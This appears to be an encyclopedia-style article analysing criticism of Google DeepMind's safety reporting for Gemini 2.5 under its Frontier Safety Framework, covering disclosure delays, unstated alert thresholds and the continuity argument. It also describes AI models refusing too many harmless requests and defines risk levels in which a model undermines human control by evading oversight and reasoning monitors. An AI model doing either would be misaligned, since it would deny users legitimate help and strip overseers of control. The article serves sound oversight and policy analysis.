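# Criticism of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model cards under its Frontier Safety Framework

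## Google's Frontier Safety Framework and the Gemini 2.5 models

Gemini 2.5 is a family of AI models that Google released in 2025. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, tested the strongest of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as preparing a biological attack or breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure. It followed its own rules, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), and concluded that the model had reached none of the framework's danger levels. Critics objected that Google published the results weeks after the public gained access to the model and that its first safety document on the model gave little detail. Their main complaint was that readers could not check Google's conclusion without knowing which score would have counted as dangerous.

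### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how close an AI model has come to an ability that would let people cause severe harm. Developers can seldom test directly whether, for example, a model would enable an amateur to make a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that they believe correlate with the dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes four kinds of test. The model may answer multiple-choice questions, for instance on how to synthesise a pathogen. Experts may grade its free-form answers to open questions. It may work as an agent, taking many steps with software tools to carry out activities that a real attack would require. In a human uplift trial, people attempt a hard task with the model's help, and testers measure the "uplift", or how much better they do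 than they could without it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google relied on multiple-choice questions, graded answers and agent tasks.

A model's score also depends on how hard the testers try. Better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts and extra training can all raise it. The researchers use "capability elicitation" to mean searching for the score that a motivated attacker could plausibly reach. They cite Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a public set of cybersecurity tests up to twentyfold, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. Testers can always do a little more, and the researchers regard the right amount of effort as an open question.

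Low scores on proxy tasks support what safety researchers call an inability argument, which holds that the model probably lacks the dangerous ability, so its developer can release it without special safeguards. The argument fails if the tasks are a poor stand-in for the harm or if the testers gave up too early. It also requires someone to decide how high a score must be to cause concern.

The argument for sharing such results with outsiders predates Gemini 2.5. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that evaluations should guide decisions about training, releasing and securing a model. It also argued that developers should report the results to policymakers and others who could act on the risk. The paper considered a developer's own tests essential, because its staff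 know the model and have deeper access to it than outsiders. It also called for outside research and independent audits, but noted that few organisations could yet do such audits. While auditors remain scarce, the company that sells a model also runs most of the tests on it, and others can check that work mainly through what the company publishes.

In May 2024, Google was among 16 companies that agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them all. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and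 report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They may withhold details that would increase the risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. The text closes with the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It does not specify who should be able to do so. Much of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 concerns that omission, because Google can make the assessment internally, while its critics want enough information to make it themselves.

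### Version 2.0 of the framework

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first version of the FSF on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, as an exploratory document that it hoped to implement in full by early 2025. Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025) and so just within the Seoul deadline. Version 2.0 was in force for all the Gemini 2.5 models that Google released between March and August 2025. Google DeepMind replaced it with version 3.0 that September.

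Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is nine pages long and consists largely of statements of intent, in which Google "intends" to test and "aims" to share. Google reserves the right to change its approach and warns that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other AI companies adopt similar ones.

The framework starts from Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set each level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Google describes the levels as conservative and acknowledges that it does not know how far they would translate into real-world harm. Five of the seven CCLs concern people misusing a model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks,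 cyberattacks, or machine learning research. The other two concern deceptive alignment, Google's term for the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control over it.

| CCL | What the model can do at this level | Safeguard that Google recommends |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Help a poorly resourced actor so much with scientific procedures that the actor becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties than without generative AI | RAND security level 2 |
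| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete cyberattacks on weakly defended organisations, for example by automating them fully | RAND security level 2 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Help people carry out high-impact attacks, such as those on well-defended organisations or national infrastructure, at a tenth or less of the cost with 2024 AI tools | RAND security level 2 |
| Machine learning research uplift 1 | Speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 | RAND security level 3 |
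| Machine learning research autonomy 1 | Do the whole of AI research and development by itself, at a cost that competes with human researchers who use AI tools | RAND security level 4 |
| Instrumental reasoning 1 | Work out the details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning |
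| Instrumental reasoning 2 | The same, even when someone monitors the relevant outputs, including the written reasoning | None yet; Google lists this as future work |

The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation. Higher numbers mean stronger protection against theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Theft matters because anyone who has the weights can remove most of the safeguards.

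None of the seven definitions contains a test score. The misuse levels describe effects in the world, such as an attacker's costs or the speed of AI research, which no laboratory test measures directly. Google uses test scores in the framework's next step, early warning evaluations, which it intends to run regularly on its most powerful models and on any model that might be an exceptional advance over earlier ones. Each set of evaluations has an alert threshold, a result indicating that a model may reach the CCL before Google tests again. Google sets this threshold below the CCL and calls the distance between them the safety buffer. During the tests, it tries to give the model suitable scaffolding, the software that supplies tools and instructions, so that the result also reflects the products others will build on the model. If progress is faster than the buffer allows for, Google may test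 more often or move the threshold. It may also bring in outside evaluators. Version 2.0 does not give the alert threshold for any CCL or the interval between tests.

### What follows from an alert threshold and from a CCL

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google commits to assessing how close the model is to the CCL and how serious the risk is, with internal and external experts as needed. The assessment informs a response plan that a governance body must review and approve. The framework names three possible bodies, all internal to Google: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. If the model is still far from the CCL, more frequent or additional testing may be enough. Most plans will centre on mitigations, which protect the model's weights and guard against misuse. An alert does not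 by itself stop Google from releasing the model, but the plan may put release or further development on hold if the available mitigations look inadequate.

A model that reaches a misuse CCL faces a stricter procedure. Google first builds safeguards against the ability in question, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, and detecting and responding to misuse. It then tests how robust they are and presents the results in a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an appropriate level. Google may release the model generally only after the governance body finds the safety case adequate for each CCL the model has reached. After release, Google updates the safety case as it learns from red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, explained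 that the company now applied this process to every misuse CCL because all critical capabilities warranted it.

The framework requires a review before general availability when a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). Google defines general availability as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses, so a release labelled "Experimental" or "Preview" can fall outside the requirement. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public under those labels for almost three months. It found that the model had reached no CCL, so the review was not required, but a future model that did reach one could be released to the public in the same way before its review.

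The procedure for deceptive alignment is less settled, but Google expects it to follow the same pattern. The safety case could argue that the model has not reached the first instrumental reasoning level and so cannot substantially undermine human control. Alternatively, it could argue that an automated monitor would catch the model's malicious behaviour, which Google would test with adversarial tests called control evaluations. Once neither claim holds, Google treats the model as having reached the second level.

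The framework does not require Google to publish anything when a model reaches an alert threshold or a CCL. Its one firm passage on disclosure concerns governments, and it applies only when a model has reached a CCL and Google judges the resulting danger to the public to be "unmitigated and material". Google then aims to share information with the appropriate authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. The information may include test results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality. This pledge does not cover a model that has only reached an alert threshold, or one that has reached a CCL but whose risk Google considers mitigated. Google says that it may also consider informing other outside organisations, but version 2.0 does not commit it to publishing alert thresholds. Critics who ask for the thresholds therefore have to appeal to other promises, such as those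 made in Seoul, or argue that a credible safety claim needs them.

### The Gemini 2.5 versions and their documents

Google reports its results in model cards, which are short documents on one model, and in technical reports, which are longer papers on a model family. It publishes a technical report only after general release. Four versions of Gemini 2.5 are relevant here. Their names include dates, written month first.

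- Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental 03-25 reached the public in March 2025. Google's first card for it, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), carries the date 16 April. It lists FSF evaluations in a single bullet point among the types of test performed and gives no result for any CCL. Google at first called this version simply "Preview", which makes the early documents easy to misread.

- Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 followed in May. The card of 9 May, an expanded edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), covers both this version and Experimental 03-25 and has a finding for every CCL: none reached, with one alert threshold passed, for cyber uplift 1. Most of the evidence comes from the March version. On Preview 05-06 Google repeated only some of the cyber tests, and for the other domains it inferred from the earlier results that the newer version was unlikely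 to reach a CCL.

- The general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro came on 17 June 2025. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, a post on Google's developer blog, announced it as the 06-05 preview without changes. The technical report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives framework results for 2.5 Pro "up to version 06-05" in one place and up to 06-17 in another, and these labels describe the same model. Not all the evidence in the report comes from that model, however. Google ran the deceptive alignment tests on the March version, and the outside testers had access only to Preview 05-06.

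- Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a variant that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) appeared on 1 August. Google ran its full evaluations again because it considered the model exceptionally different from the 2.5 Pro versions it had tested before. It reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1 and that it could not yet tell whether the model had reached the CCL. Before launch it wrote a safety case and put it to its Responsibility and Safety Council, a step that version 2.0 prescribes only for a model that has reached a CCL.

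## The delayed model card of spring 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. A model card followed 22 days later, but it contained no results for any Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google added those results in a longer edition, which TIME dates to 28 April. For almost five weeks, people could use the model without knowing how it had performed on any test for dangerous capabilities. The results showed that it had crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift.

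| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google released or published | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental 03-25 | None |
| 16 April | 22 | Model card, seven pages | None |
| 28 April | 34 | Longer edition of the card, 17 pages | First CCL results, for the March version |
| 6 May | 42 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 | None yet for this version |
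| 9 May | 45 | Updated card covering both versions | Some cyber tests repeated on Preview 05-06; revised figures for the March version |
| 17 June | 84 | General release, with a technical report the same month | CCL results for 2.5 Pro |

PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, also gives the date of 28 April in its timeline, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google replaced each edition of the card with the next, so PauseAI links to archived copies of the two April editions. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs daily about AI models, recorded the release of Preview 05-06 on 6 May. Google updated the card for that version within three days.

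In the 9 May edition, Google also changed figures it had already published for the March version. It recalculated the machine learning research score using the method of METR, the research organisation that created the benchmark, and replaced the deceptive alignment results with those from newer versions of the tests. Its conclusions stayed the same. The corrections lend some support to the argument, in Google's favour, that such results take time to get right and that requiring developers to publish them on release day could lead them to rush the work.

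### The card of 16 April

Most of the first card's seven pages cover the model's architecture, training data and hardware, along with a table of benchmark scores against rival models. The section on ethics and safety, a little over two pages long, lists the kinds of testing Google carried out: evaluations during training, attacks on the model by specialist teams and software, "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the development team, and evaluations under the FSF. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions.

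Google reported numbers for only one part of this testing, the automated evaluations during training. It gave five scores, each a change relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, an older model. The new model broke Google's content policies less often on text prompts (by 3.6 percentage points), on prompts in several languages (2.1) and on prompts with images (4.2). The tone of its refusals improved by 5.7 points, and its ability to follow instructions while remaining safe improved by 12.6. Google did not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, the fall of 3.6 points took the share of bad answers from 10 per cent to 6.4 or from 4 per cent to 0.4.

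The scores also depended heavily on the version of the test. Google revised its evaluations and, in the 9 May edition, published new figures for the same model and five categories. The improvement rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points on text prompts, but fell from 4.2 to 0.8 on image prompts and from 12.6 to 4.3 on instruction following. Google warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

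Even precise scores of this kind would only have shown how often the model produced content it ought to refuse, such as hate speech or harassment, and not what it could do for someone who wants to cause severe harm, which is what CCL evaluations measure. On that subject the April card has only one bullet point, which links to the FSF without giving scores or risk domains. The main limitations that Google acknowledged were that the model refused too many harmless requests and that its refusals could sound "preachy". In the introduction, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon".

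Some press coverage understated what the card contained. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that two AI policy experts were disappointed that the document did not mention the FSF. The card did mention it, in the bullet point, but their complaint was still mostly fair. Readers could learn that Google had an evaluation programme for severe risks and had applied it to this model, but not what it had found.

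### The promises that critics invoked

Critics accused Google of breaking three voluntary undertakings. In July 2023, at a White House meeting convened by the Biden administration, Google and other leading AI companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", which meant generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The companies agreed that the reports should include their safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly in scope because Google had presented it as state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks.

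In October 2023, Google committed to a code of conduct drawn up by the G7. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, quotes the promise to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The wording is broad enough that a developer could satisfy much of it with the kind of card Google published in April.

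In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google agreed to "assess the risks posed by" its frontier models, including "before deploying that model or system", and to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". It also agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety commitments and to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of its models.

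The Seoul promise of transparency has two exceptions, for details that would increase the risk and for commercial secrets. A separate list of best practices in AGORA's copy of the text includes a promise, without either exception, to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses.

None of the passages that critics cite sets a deadline for publication. The only step that the Seoul text requires before deployment is risk assessment. A company could therefore test a model thoroughly, release it and publish the results a month later without violating the quoted wording. But most people would expect a company that promises to inform the public about a model's risks to do so at about the time of release, because the information is of little use to them afterwards. If Google meant something else, it could have announced in advance how long after a release it would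 publish.

### The criticism of March and April

Within days of the release, Transformer called it one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. If Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed those models, as Google's benchmark results suggested, it might pose the same danger, and nobody outside Google could tell. Transformer argued that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders cannot know whether a company has tested its model unless it publishes the results. It did not claim that Google had skipped its tests.

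Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would accept a manufacturer that brought a car or plane to market quickly and looked into safety later, but that AI companies were doing just that. She attributed the decline in safety standards to pressure to be first and to dominate the market. The comparison fits Google only if its safety tests were late as well as its report, and Google maintained that they were not.

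Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, criticised Google both before and after the card appeared. On 9 April he argued that companies unable to keep their own basic transparency promises were releasing models too quickly, and that lawmakers would have to set requirements they could not shirk. A week later he called the new card "meager" and described a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he offered two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished testing the model before release, and might still not have finished. Or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users.

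Later events suggest that Google had no such policy. It published its first CCL results on 28 April, while the model was still a preview, seven weeks before its general release. These events do not show whether the tests were complete on 25 March. The 28 April edition came only 12 days after the first card, which might mean that Google was still testing in April, or that it had the results and was still writing them up.

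The two experts whom Gülen quotes had wider complaints. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected that Google had released so little information, so long after launch, that it was impossible to verify whether the company was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, noted that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Google had also released no report for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model announced the week before, though a spokesperson promised one soon. Woodside hoped that Google would start publishing more often and would cover models that it had not yet deployed publicly. Covering undeployed models would go beyond the White House pledge, which concerned only public releases.

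Other developers' safety reporting was also late, brief or missing. According to TIME, OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same interval as for Gemini's first card. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report on it by late August. But Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI promptly published a safety report on o3 and o4-mini, which it released on the day Google's card appeared.

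### Google's reasons and the Seoul wording

Google first explained the missing model card by saying that the release was experimental. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google used such releases to make a model available in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it before the production launch. She said Google would publish a model card at that launch, with details of the safety tests it had already run. But days earlier, TIME reports, Google had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and said on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

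The quoted Seoul wording contains no exemption for experiments, and "deploying" is a natural word for giving a model to hundreds of millions of people. The "experimental" label also had little to do with the model itself, since the "Preview" in the April card was the same version as Experimental 03-25. By Doshi's account, Google did not have to publish a card for this model in late March, yet it published one three weeks later under the new name, well before the production launch. The distinction between experimental and general releases does match the FSF, which requires a review before general availability, but Google's internal protocol cannot narrow a promise it made to governments.

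In Google's second reply, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the model had undergone "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". If this testing covered severe risks, Google kept its promise to assess the model before deploying it, even though it published the results late. But the statement names only two kinds of evaluation, the same two for which the April card reports findings on content policy, and it does not mention the FSF.

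The model cards do not make clear whether Google ran the FSF tests on the March version before releasing it. The April edition lists the FSF evaluations among activities that "were held prior to release". The May edition omits "prior to release" and mentions the FSF tests in a separate sentence instead of in the list. This may be only an editing change, since the May edition covers a second version of the model. Neither edition gives the dates of the FSF tests on the March version.

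The May card also gives a different basis for the release. In it, Google wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Under the framework, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google can in effect rely on that result for later models until the next round of tests. On this reasoning, Google did not need CCL results for Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Google later found that the new model had reached no CCL, as it had expected. Inferring risk from an older model is a form of risk assessment, but it is weaker than testing the new model itself. Outsiders also could not check the inference because, by Woodside's account, Google had published no dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.0 either.

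Google may have kept its promise to assess risk before deployment either by testing the new model or by relying on tests of the old one. Its documents do not show which. If it relied on the old tests, it released the new model before learning that the model had crossed an alert threshold.

After the card appeared, a spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more complete safety report would follow "once per model family". The Seoul passages at issue do not specify how often a company must report, so this schedule does not violate their wording. Bankston objected that versions a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, can behave very differently from the original model, and a single report per family might miss them. A family can also be large. Google's June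 technical report on 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash also covers two older models, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. Google reported on 2.5 Pro more often than its reply implied, through the card editions of 28 April and 9 May.

In its replies to Fortune and TIME, Google did not use its strongest defence, which was that the commitments set no date for publication. It also did not invoke the Seoul exceptions for risky or commercially sensitive information. Those exceptions would have been hard to apply to the CCL results, since Google published the results within five weeks of the release and evidently did not consider them too dangerous or too valuable to share.

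### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI kept campaigning on the issue after Google had published its results. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* announced a protest for 30 June, which the group expected to be its largest, with more than 100 people. On 29 August its British branch, PauseAI UK (2025), released an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 British parliamentarians from several parties. They included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary; Baroness Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights; and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford.

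The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they asked Google to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish safety evaluation reports on a set timetable for every future release. They also asked it to name the government agencies and independent testers involved in testing each release and to give the exact test dates. The Seoul wording leaves open what counts as deploying a model and when the public should hear about its risks, and the first two requests would settle both questions.

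In its own timeline, PauseAI makes a narrower accusation than the letter does. It says Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because the first safety report came almost a month after release and did not mention external testing. PauseAI alleges an explicit violation only of the promise to explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. The card of 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in the documents Google published up to June.

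This is the best supported of the charges. Google promised to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so it did not have to involve anyone. It could have kept its promise by stating that no government had tested the model. The charge rests on the unanswered question and the unnamed testers.

Google replied on the day of the letter. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo rigorous checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". The company then gave TIME some of the information critics had sought since April, saying it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

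TIME published the answer 157 days after the release. It named testers but did not explain what each had examined or how Google had used their findings in its assessment. None of the names TIME printed was an American agency, although the Seoul text calls for companies to share details they cannot publish with their home governments, which in Google's case is the United States.

Google also told TIME that the British institute had received the model only after 25 March. The technical report also suggests late access, since the outside testers it describes worked with Preview 05-06, which Google released six weeks after the first version. Outside testers who receive a model after its release can still find faults for the developer to fix, but their findings cannot inform the decision to release it. The spokesperson had described outside checks as part of Google's development process, which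 would lead most readers to assume that they came before the release. Late access does not clearly break the Seoul text, which calls for external results only "as appropriate", but it does weaken Google's claim that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, used the episode to argue for "real regulation" instead of voluntary pledges. He told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and that other companies appeared to have broken their promises too. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary at the time, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for AI legislation to align more closely with the Trump administration.

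Google's known response to the letter is still its 29 August statements to the press, and Hassabis has not publicly answered the three requests. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for a different kind of outside scrutiny, urging the United States to create a body with the power to screen the world's most advanced models and to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grow.

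## How a score becomes a finding of "not reached"

Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro produced scores, while the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) describe effects in the world. Google uses its alert thresholds to get from one to the other. In the card of 9 May 2025, Google presented the inference in roughly these steps:

1. Google tests a model and compares the result with the alert threshold for a CCL.
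2. If the result is lower, Google concludes that the model lacks the critical capability, because the CCL lies well above the threshold.
3. Google assumes that the models it develops before the next regular tests will not reach the CCL either, because it expects capabilities to grow by less than the safety buffer in that time.
4. Google can release all these models without the safety case that a misuse CCL would require.

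Google weakened the third step in its technical report, *Gemini 2.5*. It replaced the card's "we can assume" with a statement that later models are "unlikely" to reach the CCL. The new wording is more accurate because a buffer makes it less likely that a model will reach the CCL unexpectedly, but does not rule it out. Google did not indicate how unlikely that is.

The results tables in both documents list all seven CCLs as "CCL not reached", including cyber uplift 1, whose alert threshold the model passed. This makes it easy to misread the finding as meaning that the model stayed under every alert threshold. The inference above starts from a score below the threshold, so it cannot support the verdict on cyber uplift 1. For that CCL, Google instead pointed to the hard challenges that the model still failed.

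### Approximate continuity

The third step depends on what Google calls the approximate continuity assumption, for which the card cites section 3.5 of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper assumes that general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It does not assume that progress is smooth over calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, the inputs could grow so fast that capabilities would leap ahead within months, and the assumption would still hold.

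The researchers can tolerate a sudden gain if it does not take a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step, and if such gains are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense. The gain should also be confined to a narrow skill, because the skills the model still lacks would then probably prevent it from completing a real task. The safety margin has to be wider when progress is less predictable, and beyond some point no company could afford a wide enough margin.

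Their evidence is stronger for broad measures than for narrow ones. They cite Owen, who predicted combined scores on large sets of tasks to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating over a tenfold increase in computing power. Scores on individual tasks are less regular. On most tasks where researchers have reported sudden gains, the gain was no more than 50 points, and a literature search found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring more than 90 per cent. The two examples they give, one from GPT-3 and one from GPT-4, each involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power or more. The researchers conclude that the evidence for continuity is "relatively robust".

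But alert thresholds apply to narrow tests. Google's main test for cyber uplift has only 12 hard challenges, so one more success raises the solve rate by about eight points. A 20-point error is tolerable in a forecast but could use up much of a buffer. The researchers would reply that a spike in one skill does little harm while others lag behind. This argument is stronger for a model acting alone than for one helping a person, who may already have the skills the model lacks.

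Rohin Shah, the paper's first author and Google DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment, defended the inference in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recorded on 4 December 2025. He stressed that he was speaking for himself. He saw no reason to worry about a new model if the previous model, or tests run a month ago, came in under the threshold, because a giant leap in that time is very unlikely and the buffer covers a small one. He also thought that requiring these tests before every release would push staff to make them quick to run, when they could make better tests with more time. As evidence of smooth progress, he cited work with the research group Epoch AI that combined many benchmarks into one capability score. The scores of models since 2020 lie close to a straight line when plotted against release date.

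Shah limited his defence to models' capabilities. He said a model's behavioural tendencies can change considerably between versions, because small changes late in training may have large effects. A safety argument that relies on a model's good behaviour therefore needs new tests before release.

Even smooth progress can use up a buffer quickly, so how often Google tests matters as much as how wide the buffer is. According to Google's technical report, the Gemini Pro line improved fivefold on Aider Polyglot and twofold on SWE-bench Verified, both coding benchmarks, in about a year. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts gains in software efficiency, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 2.0 dropped these figures, and the model card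 mentions only a "regular cadence". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed a later version, scored Google at 10 per cent on evaluation frequency, on the grounds that the company did not describe its safety buffer or what determines how often it tests.

### When the inference holds

A simple model shows how large the buffer has to be. It puts capability and test results on a single scale and uses five quantities:

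- *s* is the score that Google measures.
- *g* is the capability that the testers miss because their elicitation is imperfect.
- *d* is the growth in capability before the next test.
- *T* is the alert threshold.
- *C* is the score at which a model would reach the CCL.

The tested model's real capability is *s* + *g*. By the next test, Google may have a model with a capability of *s* + *g* + *d*, and the CCL remains out of reach only if that sum is below *C*. Google's rule has to work for any score under the threshold, including one just under it. Staying below *T* therefore rules out the CCL only if

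*C* − *T* ≥ *g* + *d*.

The left side is the safety buffer. It has to cover both the capability testers missed and the capability Google will add before it tests again.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.60 and the CCL is 0.90, which leaves a buffer of 0.30. Suppose also that a model scores 0.58 and its capability will grow by 0.15 before the next test. The table compares two levels of elicitation.

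| | Testers miss 0.10 | Testers miss 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score, *s* | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Tested model's real capability, *s* + *g* | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Capability before the next test, *s* + *g* + *d* | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| What the buffer must cover, *g* + *d* | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Does staying below the threshold rule out the CCL? | Yes | No |

An outsider would see the same below-threshold score in both cases. With the weaker elicitation, the tested model is still below the CCL, at 0.78, but Google could develop a model that crosses it before running the tests again. The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro has not reached a CCL is therefore safer than the claim that its successors will not reach one before the next test.

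A model's distance from the threshold also matters. With the same invented buffer, a model that scored 0.40 would be safely below the threshold even if the testers had underestimated it by 0.30, since 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 is 0.85. Readers who know the score but not the threshold cannot tell whether a model passed comfortably or barely.

Google published the scores for most of its tests but gave no alert thresholds for CBRN, cyberattacks or deceptive alignment. It only partly described its alert threshold for machine learning research, which it based on an average score and set above human performance. It did not estimate how much capability its testers had missed or how much it expected models to improve between tests.

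The technical report describes some of the elicitation. In the cyber tests, the model could run commands and Python scripts, and the software around it prompted it to plan and adjust its plans. Google gave it between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge, depending on the set, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This generous scoring reduces the risk of missing an ability, but it does not show what better tools would have added.

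*C* is the hardest quantity to establish because someone must translate a real-world effect into a test result. The researchers who proposed the continuity assumption acknowledge this difficulty. For example, a threshold might be helping an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases their ability to cause severe harm. Before anyone can design a test for that threshold, they must decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count, which requires an enormous amount of work on how attacks might unfold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on good testing practice, acknowledges that the ability to define a suitable threshold varies. It recommends that developers justify why a given level of capability makes the threat more likely, and that experts agree on whether a model has exceeded that level. Google may have done both internally, but its Gemini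 2.5 documents do not include such a justification.

### The objection to unstated thresholds

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the test reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He complained that the companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety. He accepted that Google's cyber results were "low enough to suggest" that its models lacked dangerous abilities, but said Google had not disclosed its thresholds or "what exactly would change its mind".

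Google published a score and a conclusion, but readers also need the threshold, and some account of where the CCL lies, to judge whether the conclusion follows from the score. This objection holds even if Gemini 2.5 Pro is not dangerous. If a company doesn't state in advance which result would count against safety, it can also decide after seeing a high score that the test was too easy. That may be the right decision, but outsiders can't tell whether the company made it on the merits or because it was convenient.

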